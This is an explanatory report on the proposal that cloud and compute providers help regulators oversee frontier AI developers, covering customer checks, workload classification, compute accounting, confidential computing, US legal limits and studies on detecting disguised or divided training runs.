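# "Governing Through the Cloud": cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation

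## What the paper proposes and whom it covers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they already use banks against money laundering. Compute providers are firms that supply large-scale computing power for artificial intelligence to outside customers or their own AI teams. The best known are big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A provider would secure the AI systems on its machines, keep records of who uses them, check what its largest customers do and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. The authors offer this as a conceptual model and say it is not a policy blueprint ready for use.

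"Governing Through the Cloud" starts from the problem of self-reporting. In early 2024, China, the European Union, Britain and the United States were all trying to make developers disclose more about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, but regulators mostly had to take the answers on trust. Frontier development happens largely inside private companies, which the authors thought had growing incentives to obscure their results. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, provided practical ways to gather evidence independently, such as random inspections, so a regulator would have had trouble finding out if a company trained a very large model without reporting it.

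The company's compute provider would have known something about it because of the computing that training requires. Training uses data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. For a frontier model, this takes so much arithmetic that thousands or tens of thousands of AI accelerators have to share the work. These are chips designed to do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H100. They exchange data constantly, so in 2024 developers had to put them in one place, with fast links between them and enough power and cooling. Inference, which runs the finished model to produce outputs, also needs large data centers when many people use the model.

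Such facilities are expensive to build, but they cost less per chip to run as they grow. Many developers therefore rent, usually through Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), in which customers run software of their choice on computers in someone else's data center. The same costs also concentrate ownership in a few firms. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator that wanted information about frontier training from a source other than the developer would therefore have only a handful of firms to ask.

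### Where the idea came from

Microsoft, one of those firms, had already suggested something similar. In *Governing AI*, a policy paper of May 2023, it called for licensing highly capable models and the data centers behind them. It also borrowed from banking the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Microsoft raised the possibility that data center operators would report to a regulator any use of computing that looked like a large training run.

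In October 2023, Egan and Heim developed the KYC idea into a proposal to the US government, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were responding in part to a gap in export controls. The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could rent the same chips through the cloud, and US providers didn't have to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban. They pointed out that nobody can recall a chip after export, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and switch off access at any time.

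Five months later, on March 13, 2024, Heim and Egan published "Governing Through the Cloud" with Tim Fist, Sihao Huang, Stephen Zekany, Robert Trager, Maike Osborne and Noa Zilberman. The eight came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, several parts of the University of Oxford (including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), the Harvard Kennedy School, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress. Their proposal went further than the KYC scheme. Providers would look at what customers do as well as who they are, and the rules would also cover the deployment of finished models, which Egan and Heim had earlier set aside.

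"Governing Through the Cloud" draws on precedents from other industries. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. These duties cover nearly everything the paper proposes for compute providers. Banks must keep records, identify their customers and act against illicit money flows. Compute providers themselves already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

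Egan and Heim's history of banking regulation is less encouraging than the analogy with banks suggests. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report certain transactions from 1972 onward, but regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only in 1985, after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and customers then became more evasive. Compliance is also expensive. One estimate put the cost to US financial institutions at $40.7 billion in 2022. The cost should be far lower for computing, because so few providers and customers are involved. The lesson about enforcement applies more directly, since a duty on an intermediary achieves little until someone enforces it.

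### Four roles and one customer

Suppose a developer wants to rent 30,000 accelerators for four months. Before training starts, the cloud provider acts as a *securer*. It guards the building, updates the low-level software on its hardware and isolates the developer's machines from those of other customers.

As a *record keeper*, the provider stores the name on the contract, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use, most of which it already collects for billing. Combined across customers and stripped of names, these records can show a government where AI computing is going. After an accident, the full records can help investigators trace a model back to the company that built it.

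As a *verifier*, the provider actively seeks information, confirming who controls the developer and comparing the developer's account of its work with what the provider can observe of the machines' use from outside. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several small models, which could fall under lighter rules than one large model. The provider would check whether the pattern of use matches that claim and flag the case if it does not.

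Finally, as an *enforcer*, the provider might withhold the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. It might also limit the developer's computing during an inquiry, or close the account.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government separately. In many cases the provider would hand over its records only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For very large training runs, a regulator might require the provider to report each one without being asked. They also distinguish verification from enforcement. A tip from law enforcement may justify cutting off a customer even if the provider has noticed nothing odd in the account, and a violation the provider finds may lead to a fine or a referral.

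This arrangement limits what governments learn about customers who obey the law, which is its main privacy advantage. But it also makes the regulator depend on the provider's judgment and honesty. If a provider sees a suspicious training run and does not report it, the regulator is no better off than under self-reporting.

### Security

Unlike the other roles, the securer's role is one the customer also wants filled, because an AI developer has strong reasons to protect its weights, algorithms and training data from theft. Weights are especially exposed because they are a file, and Microsoft called moving them across borders "trivial".

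Providers and customers divide the work by layers. The provider looks after three of them:

- the premises, with locks, cameras and guards;
- the hardware, which includes security updates, safe disposal of old machines, control over which staff can touch the equipment, and separation between customers;
- the network, with firewalls and similar barriers.

The customer is responsible for whatever it controls. It has to protect the data that its workloads collect or produce, train its employees and decide which of them can access what. Physical security at the data center doesn't help if one of the developer's engineers gives away a password. Many providers sell or give away tools for protecting data, such as encrypted storage and access management systems, but the customer has to use them properly.

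Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a customer that follows industry best practice can together stop most opportunistic attackers. They call the same measures "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced experts, such as state-backed hacking groups. Opportunists move on if they find no easy way in, but a stolen frontier model is valuable enough, commercially and as a tool for misuse, to justify a long and expensive effort aimed at one target. This is expert judgment, since the paper doesn't test any data center's defenses, though it does cite successful attacks on large providers.

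"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes that regulators set higher security standards for any provider whose infrastructure can train frontier models. Precedents include the rules for data centers that hold health or defense data, and FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, which sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The argument for requiring this security by law, even when customers already want it, is that the theft of a model could hurt people outside the contract between provider and customer. So could an attack that shut down a widely used model on which other services depend.

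Concentration has both security benefits and risks. A provider that improves its defenses better protects every developer it serves, and it can afford measures that a single customer could not. But a provider that hosts several frontier developers is also a more valuable target than any one of them.

### Whose computing counts

"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes a scheme for the very few customers that use enough computing to train or deploy a frontier model, on workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The scheme excludes small companies and individuals who rent a few accelerators. It probably also excludes most of the world's AI computing. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI gives what it calls a tentative estimate that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The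 rest goes to smaller developers and to other uses, such as the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

Services that offer ready-made models are also outside the definition. A business that builds a product on another company's chatbot cannot use the underlying chips for its own purposes, so the firm that sells it access is not acting as a compute provider in the paper's sense. Platforms that fall between ready-made models and rented computing power count if they give the customer enough freedom over the hardware.

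In-house computing, by contrast, is included. The authors prefer "compute provider" to "cloud provider" partly so that the term covers companies such as Meta, which mainly supply their own computing power. They write that no company should escape the rules by classing its use as internal. Egan and Heim had treated covering in-house computing as a possible extension that needed more research.

### When provider and developer are the same firm

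A rule can easily cover companies that train models in their own data centers, but getting truthful reports from them is harder. An intermediary is useful only if its interests differ from those of the party it checks. When the provider and the developer are the same company, the provider's report is a self-report, and the scheme was meant to avoid relying on those.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that provider and developer both profit from rapid progress in AI, so where the two are one firm or close partners there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Their examples from 2024 were Google, which builds data centers for its own products, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon. Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 on it.

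The table indicates how much of the frontier this now describes. It gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

| Developer | Computing in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, from Microsoft and others |
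| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its own data centers |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for about 52% of the five developers' computing. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), but the share stays near or above half across that range. So roughly half of this computing has no independent provider to act as an intermediary between developer and regulator.

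Developers that rent their compute are not always independent of their suppliers either. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that some of the company's compute suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. A supplier would hesitate to report a customer of that size, even if it owned no shares in it.

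Other changes since 2024 have loosened the ties. OpenAI now also rents from Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center built by its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. A provider that competes with its customer has less reason to cover for it. It may be tempted to use its checks to learn the rival's secrets, or to enforce the rules more strictly against that rival. Anthropic may also move some of its computing in-house. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it intends to set up its own data centers.

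The remedies Heim and colleagues discuss vary in strength. Direct inspection by the regulator is the most convincing for in-house computing, because the regulator has no stake in the result. A registry of advanced chips would help inspectors know how many to expect. Whistleblower schemes could work alongside these measures, and Egan and Heim had suggested financial rewards like those used against money laundering. But such schemes depend on an employee who recognizes a violation and is willing to risk their career to report it.

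"Governing Through the Cloud" also proposes licensing the providers. A provider that cheated could lose its license or its supply of new chips. That threat may be too severe to be believable against a company like Google, because closing its data centers would also hurt thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. Smaller penalties would probably work better, as they did with the banks. Limits on partnerships, including through antitrust law, could keep suppliers and developers independent of each other, but they would not affect a laboratory inside its parent company unless a government was prepared to break the company up.

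Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on inspection for Google, Meta and SpaceX. Inspection requires public officials with the expertise and the legal right to enter. Egan and Heim thought the US government would probably need new legal authority even to bring in-house computing under a KYC scheme.

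## What a provider can find out about a customer

When a developer rents from an independent provider, the scheme depends on how much the provider can learn without reading the developer's code. Heim and colleagues sort the available information into five levels.

| Level | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it reveals | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, IP address | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it, yes |
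| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, at least some providers | Probable type and size of the job | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| Readings from single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | Type and size, more precisely | Yes, with a similar loss |
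| Code and data | Program, settings, training data | No | What the model is learning and from what | Unclear |

"Governing Through the Cloud" draws on interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and on public documents, including the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three smaller firms. These sources are reasonable evidence of what providers collect, although no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and bills use. The evidence for the last column is weaker because it rests on the authors' judgment, and they report no attempt to fool a provider. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates billing records as usable today, but bases that rating largely on Heim and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

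Billing records are hard to fake because a customer that needs 30,000 chips has to order and pay for that many. Readings from individual machines are less dependable because a customer may rent whole machines as "bare metal" and control all the software on them. The provider then has trouble measuring how busy each chip is, though it still runs the network.

### Establishing who the customer is

Customer details are the easiest data to falsify, yet the other checks depend on them. A provider can add up a customer's computing use only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer.

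Providers may already hold legal names, government identity documents, tax numbers, bank details, and the locations and devices people log in from. For customers that want frontier-scale computing, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence", the closer checks that banks make on riskier clients. These checks extend beyond the company that signs the contract to its ultimate, or "beneficial", owners, and can include commissioning an intelligence report on them.

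A newly registered company that orders 20,000 accelerators could have valid papers and still be a front for a firm under US sanctions. Only an inquiry into its funding and ownership would reveal this. Such an inquiry is slow and expensive, but very few customers would need one. By contrast, the rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required identity checks on every foreign customer.

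Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, notes that foreign actors could use stolen credentials or shell companies, or buy access to accounts that a provider has already verified. The provider would therefore have to check customers during the contract as well as when the account opens. Heim and colleagues also worried about AI-made forgeries, citing a website that claimed in early 2024 to produce fake identity documents with neural networks. Forged company records might get a customer through an inquiry into ownership and funding, though a forged passport alone would not.

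Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for any one provider. Coordination is harder, because a customer that one provider turns away can try another, or move to another country.

### Working out what the customer is running

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from outward signs. The main aim is to recognize large-scale training and inference, and to tell them apart from other work that uses the same chips, such as graphics and scientific simulation. Heim and colleagues outline a procedure:

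1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialize, so the list may be short, and the provider can ignore customers who use anything else.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the readings, labeled by type of job. Providers with similar equipment could pool their data.
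3. It sets thresholds that separate one type from another, either by hand or by training a machine-learning classifier, and tests them on the labeled data.
4. When a customer asks for a listed configuration, the provider verifies its identity and takes a declaration of what it intends to run.
5. Once the job is running, automated classification checks the declaration against the readings.
6. The provider investigates doubtful cases, for instance by asking the customer for an explanation, as a bank would about an odd transfer.

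"Governing Through the Cloud" predicted that the chips used for frontier training in 2024 would work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. Inference is usually more variable. AI also tends to use less precise numbers than scientific computing, which helps to tell them apart. Changes to the weights in memory would be an even clearer sign of training, because only training changes them, but providers had no way to observe this.

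The customer's declaration makes the task easier, because testing a specific claim takes less evidence than identifying an unknown job. Getting labeled data is a bigger problem, because a provider can't afford to train a frontier model just to record the patterns that training produces. At the largest scale, it would need simulations or customers willing to label their own jobs. The patterns also change as developers adopt new methods and chips. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model generates outputs while it learns.

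Published classifiers have reached about 95% accuracy, but on smaller and more standardized jobs than a commercial provider would see. Ansari rates the technique as ready only where customers cooperate. For now, it seems better suited to choosing which customers to question than to proving a violation.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting estimates the size of a job instead of its type. The basic formula is:

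**operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Heim and colleagues use 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, as an example. They say in a footnote that to reach it, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, meaning that the chips average 34% of their peak speed.

That number of chips is too high. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the standard H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. This figure assumes that the chip can skip half the values in a calculation because they are zero. Ordinary training cannot count on that, so the relevant peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, which gives:

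60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

About 38,000 chips would therefore reach 10²⁶. With the H100 NVL, a slower version of the chip, the number would rise only to about 45,000. The footnote's figure would be correct at about 22% utilization, but the footnote specifies 34% and does not give the peak speed used. A provider that checked only customers using at least 60,000 chips would miss one that crossed the threshold in 90 days with 40,000. The developer imagined earlier, with 30,000 accelerators for four months, would also just reach 10²⁶ if the chips were H100s.

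"Governing Through the Cloud" calls this a theoretical estimate, which needs only billing records and an assumed utilization. A measured (or "empirical") estimate instead uses hardware readings, such as counters that record how many instructions each chip has carried out. Traffic between chips and memory can also help. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

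Measurement can also correct a provider's wrong guess about the number format. The H100's peak speed doubles if a developer trains with 8-bit numbers. About 19,000 chips could then reach 10²⁶ in 90 days at the same utilization. Counters that distinguish between formats would show which one the developer used. But Heim and colleagues say it is unusual to monitor a single customer so closely, and providers would have to explain the practice in their terms of service.

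Even without classifying workloads, a provider can use a customer's total compute as an upper bound on the size of any single training run. The largest run may be smaller, because the customer may have divided its chips among several runs, used some for inference or left some idle. The bound immediately rules out most customers. It is strict only if the provider assumes 100% utilization, since an efficient developer may do better than 34%. At 100% utilization, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers.

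The bound applies only to one provider's machines, and a developer could do part of the run elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer computing fast enough for a reportable run may deserve attention even if it leaves before reaching the threshold. Egan and Heim had earlier suggested keeping a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the threshold.

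### Checking data and tests without reading the code

Some rules depend on what a model is trained on rather than how much computing it uses. Executive Order 14110, for instance, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. From outside, a training run on DNA may look much like a run of the same size on ordinary text, and a safety test looks like any other inference. To identify either one, somebody has to examine the code or data, or trust a program that does.

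Cloud providers generally promise not to look at their customers' content. Lu reports that Amazon accesses it only with the customer's consent or when the law requires it, and that Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Customers of both can also hold the encryption keys themselves. Heim and colleagues accept these limits and call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable.

Their alternative is confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains its two main parts. First, the hardware encrypts the customer's working memory with keys that the provider's software never holds, and extends this protection to the AI accelerator. Second, in a step called attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it loaded at startup, which a remote party can check against the manufacturer's keys.

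A regulator and a developer could use attestation to verify the result of a safety test. They would first agree on a program that runs the test and reports the score. The developer would run it on its model inside the protected hardware, and the regulator would receive the score with a signed record showing that the agreed program produced it. Neither the regulator nor the provider would see the model. A similar program could check whether a training run used a forbidden dataset.

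Such evidence covers only the runs that a developer submits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote, treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. Compute accounting can help with that search. If the attested runs account for only half of the computing a customer used, the provider can ask about the rest.

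Confidential computing was available on the H100 in 2024, and providers have since built services around it. Google Cloud supports it on H100 machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Speed is no longer the main obstacle to using it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested it on the newer B300 and found that basic AI arithmetic ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Serving language models to users was 13–27% slower, because moving data between the main processor and the accelerator took longer. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one set of tests. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the tests did not cover training.

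Scale is a bigger obstacle. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the technology did not yet work across several accelerators. That is now out of date, because Yin and Wang ran protected groups of B300s, which can include up to eight chips each. But a frontier training run needs far more chips than that, and Yin and Wang leave the links between servers to future work. Even within a group, customers cannot yet obtain signed evidence about the software that controls the connections between chips.

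Regulators would also need protection against cheating by the party being checked, which may own the machines. Commercial confidential computing mainly protects an honest customer from a curious provider or an intruder. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for attesting properties of large models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware. This is reasonable when a developer rents from an independent provider, but not when Google or Meta attests to work in its own data centers. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around verification features in chips until research advances substantially.

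For now, confidential computing can support small, bounded checks, such as a safety test on a model that fits on a few chips, but it cannot yet certify a whole frontier training run. It may even reduce what a provider can find out, because a customer can turn on the encryption without agreeing to attest to anything.

### What US law might allow

Even if customers won't volunteer such proof, the US Constitution probably bars the government from ordering providers to break the encryption, Lu argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. In Lu's view, the government can require reports of objective compute metrics, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long, but forcing providers to open encrypted data would raise serious problems under both the Fourth and First Amendments.

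The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court applied this principle to the telephone numbers a person dials, as distinct from the content of the calls. Lu compares usage records to the dialed numbers, and encrypted training data to the conversation or the contents of a locked briefcase. Courts have not settled the status of encrypted data in the cloud, and they disagree about whether customers consent to searches when they accept a provider's terms of service.

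A search by a private company falls under the Fourth Amendment only if the company acts as an agent of the government. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting as one when it scanned files for child sexual abuse material. The law required Google to report any such material it knew of, but not to search for it. A provider under a legal order to inspect training data would find it much harder to claim that it was acting for its own reasons.

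The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow the government to require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, which should cover a count of chips or hours. A requirement to give an opinion on whether a model could serve malicious purposes would probably face a stricter test. Lu also argues that an order to write decryption software would compel speech, because courts have treated some code as expression. This argument is weaker, since courts do not protect purely functional code. In 2016, Apple resisted an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the courts settled the issue.

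Most of what Heim and colleagues propose is permissible under Lu's distinction. Names, billing records and estimates of operations are facts, or simple calculations from facts, that providers mostly collect for their own business. Voluntary attestation is also permissible, and Lu recommends technologies of this kind.

Workload classification comes closer to intruding on customers' privacy, although it relies on machine readings rather than content. The six interviews suggest that providers often analyze such readings already to improve their services, which supports the claim that they have their own business reasons for doing so. That claim would be weaker if a law made them collect new readings from every machine. Heim and colleagues also concede that some of this information could expose details of a customer's data. The classification is partly a matter of judgment, since a provider that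 records 40,000 chips running at a steady rate for 90 days can only infer that they were training a model.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers might report customers only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protection could cause legal trouble. Whether a customer failed to report a large run is still largely a question of fact, but if the rule concerned a model's purpose or dangerous abilities, providers would have to make the subjective assessments that Lu warns about. A duty to report every customer above a fixed number of operations would be easier to defend in court, but it would send the government more information about customers who had done nothing wrong. Those reports might also reveal little about danger, since Lu accepts that the easiest things to measure are not the ones most closely tied to risk.

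## Whether hidden or divided training can be detected

A provider that infers what its customers are running will sometimes be wrong, and the scheme's usefulness depends on how often. For evidence, Heim and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on work with the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it had reached 95% accuracy at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model architectures. That figure is only a rough guide, because a provider would instead need to separate large training runs from everything else. Research on other kinds of high-performance computing had reached similar accuracy, in some cases from power use alone.

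Heim and colleagues gave several reasons these results might not carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers who obtained the results had produced most of their labeled data by running jobs themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use. They had also tried only a few hardware configurations and sizes. And even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

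Because reportable runs are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. Suppose providers host 1,000 large workloads, 10 of them reportable. A classifier that misjudges 5% of reportable workloads and 5% of the rest would catch nine or ten of the reportable ones but also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in six would be correct. This may be tolerable if the provider's next step is to ask the customer for an explanation, as Heim and colleagues suggest. If every flag went straight to the government, most reports would be about customers who had broken no rule.

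### Tests against a customer who hides

In June 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested what happens when a customer tries to disguise training, which none of the earlier evidence shows. The test was done explicitly with the role that "Governing Through the Cloud" gives to providers in mind. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in data centers. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. The readings reveal no code or data, and collecting them does not slow the job.

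The classifier uses changes in the readings over time, usually in 30-second windows. A single snapshot would not be enough, since in a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training.

Across the whole collection, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It correctly identified 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. When no workloads were disguised, it made no mistakes on new runs as long as it had been trained on examples from every chip model. It averaged 97.6% accuracy on types of workload it had not been trained on.

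Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on, and on average 92.2% of those in a family it had not been trained on. It did worst when the adversary had studied the classifier, catching 43% of unfamiliar disguises in one such family and 87% in the other. Before retraining, detection had fallen as low as 6%. A provider would therefore have to keep its classifier secret, and could retrain it on a new disguise only after somebody had discovered that disguise.

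The classifier did much better on training that used several chips at once, catching it at least 99.6% of the time even when the disguise was new. Chips that share a training run have to exchange data, which leaves more signs to find. This is the more important case, since nobody can train a frontier model on one chip. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight data center chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands, connected by networks that Rahman and Tajdari did not test. They expect training at that scale to remain distinctive, but have not shown it.

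The false-positive rate also needs careful interpretation because it applies to half-minute windows, and a job that runs for a day contains 2,880 of them. A provider that acted on each window separately would raise an average of nearly 90 false alarms a day about a single customer that never trained anything. It would have to pool the evidence over hours before drawing a conclusion.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. An independent cloud provider can partly ensure this, though less so when the customer controls all the software on a rented machine. When a company trains models in its own data centers, the assumption fails unless the chips protect the readings.

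### Measuring power from outside

Two later studies avoid that assumption by measuring electricity with the inspector's own equipment. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on.

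Training was easiest to recognize when it updated the weights, because power use briefly drops at that point. The probe therefore gives indirect evidence of weight changes, which providers could not observe in 2024.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise it was tested against caught at least 99% of runs for three of the four, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised that to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. All these results come from a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

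A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out what such a meter could detect. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. The method needs only two power readings a second.

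In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises tested greatly reduced detection. In its most effective form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same model quality by 93%. If that held at frontier scale, hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 2 × 10²⁶, and the extra use would show up in the provider's billing records.

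The table applies these error rates to the earlier example of 1,000 large workloads, 10 of them reportable. It assumes that the other 990 involve no training.

| Source of the error rates | Reportable runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy, as in the early studies | 9 or 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, overall | 10 | 30 | 1 in 4 |
| Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes, no disguise | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
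| Kimpson and colleagues, one day, most effective disguise | 9 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

The improvement in the last row comes from watching for a whole day, which is realistic because frontier training takes weeks or months. But the last two rows both depend on simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from published work, but had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Their method also detects a rhythm in power use, so a large batch of inference jobs that repeats on a regular cycle could cause a false detection.

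The assumption about the other 990 workloads is also generous, because some would be training runs too small to report, and all these methods would flag them. The provider would still need its billing records to tell a large run from a small one. At a shared data center, it would also be hard to tell from a building-wide meter which customer was responsible. Such a meter seems best suited to companies such as Google and Meta that train in their own facilities.

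### Dividing a run among providers

A developer might also try to evade a rule by dividing its computing so that no provider sees a reportable amount. Heim and colleagues call this *structuring*, after the banking term for breaking up a large transaction to avoid having it reported.

"Governing Through the Cloud" argues that a well-chosen compute threshold would make it impractical to hide a training run by dividing it among providers. Each generation of frontier models has usually needed about ten times as much training compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a next-generation run will be about ten times the threshold, and the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Heim and colleagues consider it a "formidable challenge" even to find that many with enough capacity, and harder still to use them all without anyone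 noticing. If training runs keep growing tenfold, developers will need even more providers.

The figure of ten providers holds only for a run ten times the threshold. For a run twice the threshold, the same arithmetic gives three. Capacity is also less scarce than it was. A share of 10²⁶ operations takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days, which was a very large order in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 46 times as much computing.

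This makes it more important to track the rate of computing, as Heim and colleagues also propose. A run that reaches 10²⁶ operations in 90 days averages about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A provider that hosts only 30 of those days sees a third of the total but the full rate, so the run can exceed a limit on the rate even if that provider's share stays under a limit on the total. A provider can also measure the rate without help from other providers, whereas adding up a customer's use across several companies requires them to share commercially sensitive information about their clients, which may raise antitrust problems.

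Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn these ideas into a procedure. Fist was also one of the lead authors of "Governing Through the Cloud", so this is a development of the proposal and not an outside test. The procedure has two stages:

1. Each provider checks a job's total operations, its rate and the speed of the connections between its machines. If all three are above set limits, the job counts as training. If only one or two are, it counts as possible training.
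2. A regulator, or the providers together, combine each customer's possible training jobs. They add up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, they inspect the customer.

Seferis and Fist point out that a disguise can add activity to a training run but cannot remove the computing that the run needs, so a job that exceeds the limits will still exceed them when disguised. The procedure therefore does not need to recognize patterns in the readings, which avoids the weakness that Rahman and Tajdari found in their classifier. But it treats a large inference service much like a training run, and so produces more false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few providers and customers to be involved.

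The proposed limits suggest that quite a lot of customers would be covered. The first-stage limit is a total of about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, which about 380 H100s could reach in 90 days at 34% utilization. The rate limit would be low enough that a run below it would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that means a limit of about 3,100 H100s in continuous use. Heim and colleagues justified their scheme partly by how few customers it would affect, but catching divided runs reliably would mean monitoring many smaller customers.

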